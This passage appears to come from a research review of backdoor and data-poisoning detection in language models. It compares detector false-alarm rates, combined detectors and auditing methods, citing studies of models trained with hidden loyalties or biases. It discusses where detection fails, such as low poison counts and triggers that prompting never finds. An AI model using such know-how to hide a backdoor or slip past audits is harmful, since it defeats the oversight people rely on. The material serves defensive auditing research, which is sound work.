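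Some false alarms reveal real weaknesses in models that nobody has tampered with. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US government's TrojAI programme, describes "natural trojans", shortcuts that a model learns from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit some of these much like a planted trigger.

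### What a flag means when backdoors are rare

Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Among 100,000 models, 100 have a backdoor and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean models. About 8% of the 1,089 flagged models therefore have a backdoor.

If the attacker uses so little poison that the detector catches only 30% of backdoors, the probability that a flagged model has a backdoor falls from 8% to about 3%. Cutting the original detector's false positive rate to 0.1% would raise the probability to 47%, but an auditor would need to test about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm to establish that rate. If one in ten models from a suspicious source has a backdoor, the original detector's flags are right 91% of the time.

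The same arithmetic applies to searches of the training data. Lamerton and Roger had a language model rate 100 random conversations from each diluted dataset. At a poison rate of 12.5%, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. At 6.25%, three of five were, and at 3.125%, one of three was.

In each sample, then, the monitor gave two ordinary conversations the highest rating. Its flags became less reliable because there was less poison to find, with no sign that it became worse at recognising poison. Judging from these very small counts, it seems to catch about 40% of poisoned conversations and wrongly flag about 2% of ordinary ones. In a dataset of 10 million conversations with 250 poisoned ones, it would flag about 100 poisoned conversations and 200,000 ordinary ones. Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flagged sample is enough to justify an investigation,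 but at these rates a clean dataset would also produce many flags.

### Combining two detectors

An auditor with two detectors can flag a model if either detector flags it, or only if both do. The table continues the example of one backdoored model in 1,000, on the assumption that the two detectors are equally good and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged | Chance that a flagged model has a backdoor |
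|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 90% | 1% | 8% |
| Either detector | 99% | 2% | 5% |
| Both detectors | 81% | 0.01% | 89% |

The either-or rule catches more backdoors but nearly doubles the false alarms. In practice, the two detectors' errors are seldom independent. If both miss the same backdoored models but flag different clean ones, the rule adds false alarms without catching any more backdoors. If each threshold comes from only four clean adapters, as Lelle's did, and the two scores are unrelated among clean adapters, a new clean adapter has a 36% chance of exceeding at least one threshold.

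A single detector can have the same problem. If an auditor tries 20 phrases, and each has an independent 1% chance of looking suspicious in a clean model, 18% of clean models will cause a false alarm. Hughes and colleagues reduce false alarms by requiring a candidate trigger both to produce the feared behaviour and to pass their curvature test, which removes most jailbreaks.

Lelle's combined detector flags an adapter if either one phrase works much better than the average phrase or the weight score is too high. When the list contained no RFC citations, six of the 30 poisoned adapters were missed by at least one of the two prompt statistics, and the weight score caught all six. Lelle reports that the combination perfectly separates poisoned and clean adapters with any of the phrase lists.

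However, by Lelle's own figures, the rule would flag one clean adapter. That adapter scores 2.8 percentage points on the list without RFC citations, above the rule's threshold of 2.5 for the prompt detector. Raising the threshold would fix this, but the weight score alone caught all 30 poisoned adapters, so adding the prompt detector could only add false alarms.

The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.74 across all 34 adapters, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Both ranked the four clean adapters lowest, but that alone would produce a correlation of only 0.31. Among the poisoned adapters, the correlation was about 0.62, so those that responded weakly to prompting also tended to have weak traces in their weights. One of the six poisoned adapters that prompting missed exceeded the weight threshold by only 0.010, in units of 0.0001. A fifth clean adapter with a slightly higher score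 could raise the threshold enough for both detectors to miss that backdoor.

Results on the 7-billion-parameter model further limit the case for combining the weight score with the prompt detector. With the threshold set at the highest score among clean adapters, the weight score missed 11 of 19 poisoned adapters. The prompt detector caught all six that Lelle tested with it, so adding the weight score in that test could only have added false alarms. A second method might have been more useful on the weaker adapters, which that test left out.

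In both models, the better detector alone did as well as the combination. An auditor who doesn't know in advance which detector will work may still want to use both, but has to accept the false alarms from the one that fails.

### Whether different methods miss the same models

The TrojAI programme ran many teams' detectors on the same sets of clean and backdoored models. In each of the first nine rounds, the average correlation between two detectors' scores was between 0.68 and 0.87. This doesn't prove that the detectors missed the same models, because any two accurate detectors agree on most cases.

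Reese and colleagues also trained statistical models to combine the detectors' scores. On the test models in rounds two to nine, a combination always beat the best single detector. On a separate held-out set, single detectors won four of the nine rounds. In the question-answering round, one combination did slightly worse on that set than giving every model a 50% chance of having a backdoor. The researchers suspect that the combinations overfitted their training data. In a second analysis in the same report, combining detectors built by different teams was particularly helpful, which suggests that their mistakes differed at least partly.

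In the AuditBench tests of Sheshadri and colleagues, different methods clearly missed different behaviours. On one model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, the investigating agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the model and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. But no tool that reads or changes activations, including the autoencoder, helped to find the bias towards Anthropic researchers, which user messages written by the models had revealed.

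An extra tool can divert an agent's effort, as Petri's summaries did, so giving one agent two tools differs from running two separate audits. Another tool altered the model's activations to make its answers more honest. With it, the agent's overall success fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. The altered model often produced confessions to faults it didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. Separate audits would avoid diverting the agent's effort, but they would also produce more wrong guesses. AuditBench doesn't measure that drawback, since it has no clean models and doesn't penalise wrong guesses.

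Methods that depend on setting off the same behaviour can fail together. Lamerton and Roger tried five simple prompting methods on each of their models. None detected anything until the auditor knew which politician the model favoured. Even then, direct questions exposed the undiluted 7-billion-parameter model in only 17% of replies, and the other four methods never did. On the three diluted models, no method exceeded 3%, although the loyalty appeared in 56% to 65% of test conversations designed to set it off. Reading samples of the training data found poisoned examples for all three.

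Yan and colleagues' heavily trained models show both patterns. In one setting, the search method PICCOLO caught every model that the weight classifier missed. In another, both search methods failed completely.

### Comparing the methods

The table summarises how a smaller poison count and a lower natural frequency affect each method. In the last column, "direct" means researchers varied the quantity and measured detection, even if other things changed with it.

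| Method | Access needed | Effect of a smaller poison count | Effect of a lower natural frequency | How direct the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the training data | The training data | Harder, because false alarms outnumber the poison | Probably easier, because fewer clean examples share the trigger | Count: direct, with few datasets. Frequency: prediction only |
| Weight analysis | The weights, and usually clean models | Mixed: the attacker's output is harder to read, but norms show no steady trend | Probably easier to pick out a rare token | Count: direct, with few models per count. Frequency: indirect |
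| Monitoring activations in use | The weights, and inputs that include the trigger | Little change in one study while the backdoor worked; harder in another | A longer wait for the trigger, which may stand out more when it appears | Count: direct but conflicting. Frequency: mostly calculation |
| Dictionary features | The weights and a suitable sparse autoencoder | Unknown | Harder, because the dictionary may have no feature for the trigger | Count: none. Frequency: direct for the trigger's share of the autoencoder's training text |
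| Trigger inversion | The weights and some idea of the behaviour | Usually harder | No clear effect; single rare words were easier to find than phrases | Count: direct, but attack success usually changed too. Frequency: mixed up with length |
| Extraction of memorised data | The weights | Probably harder, because the trigger appears in fewer outputs | Probably little effect | Count: inferred from privacy research. Frequency: none |
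| Prompting from outside | The ability to send prompts | Harder, because fewer similar phrases work | Much harder to meet the trigger by chance; no effect if it is on the auditor's list | Count: direct, mainly from one series of adapters. Frequency: calculation |
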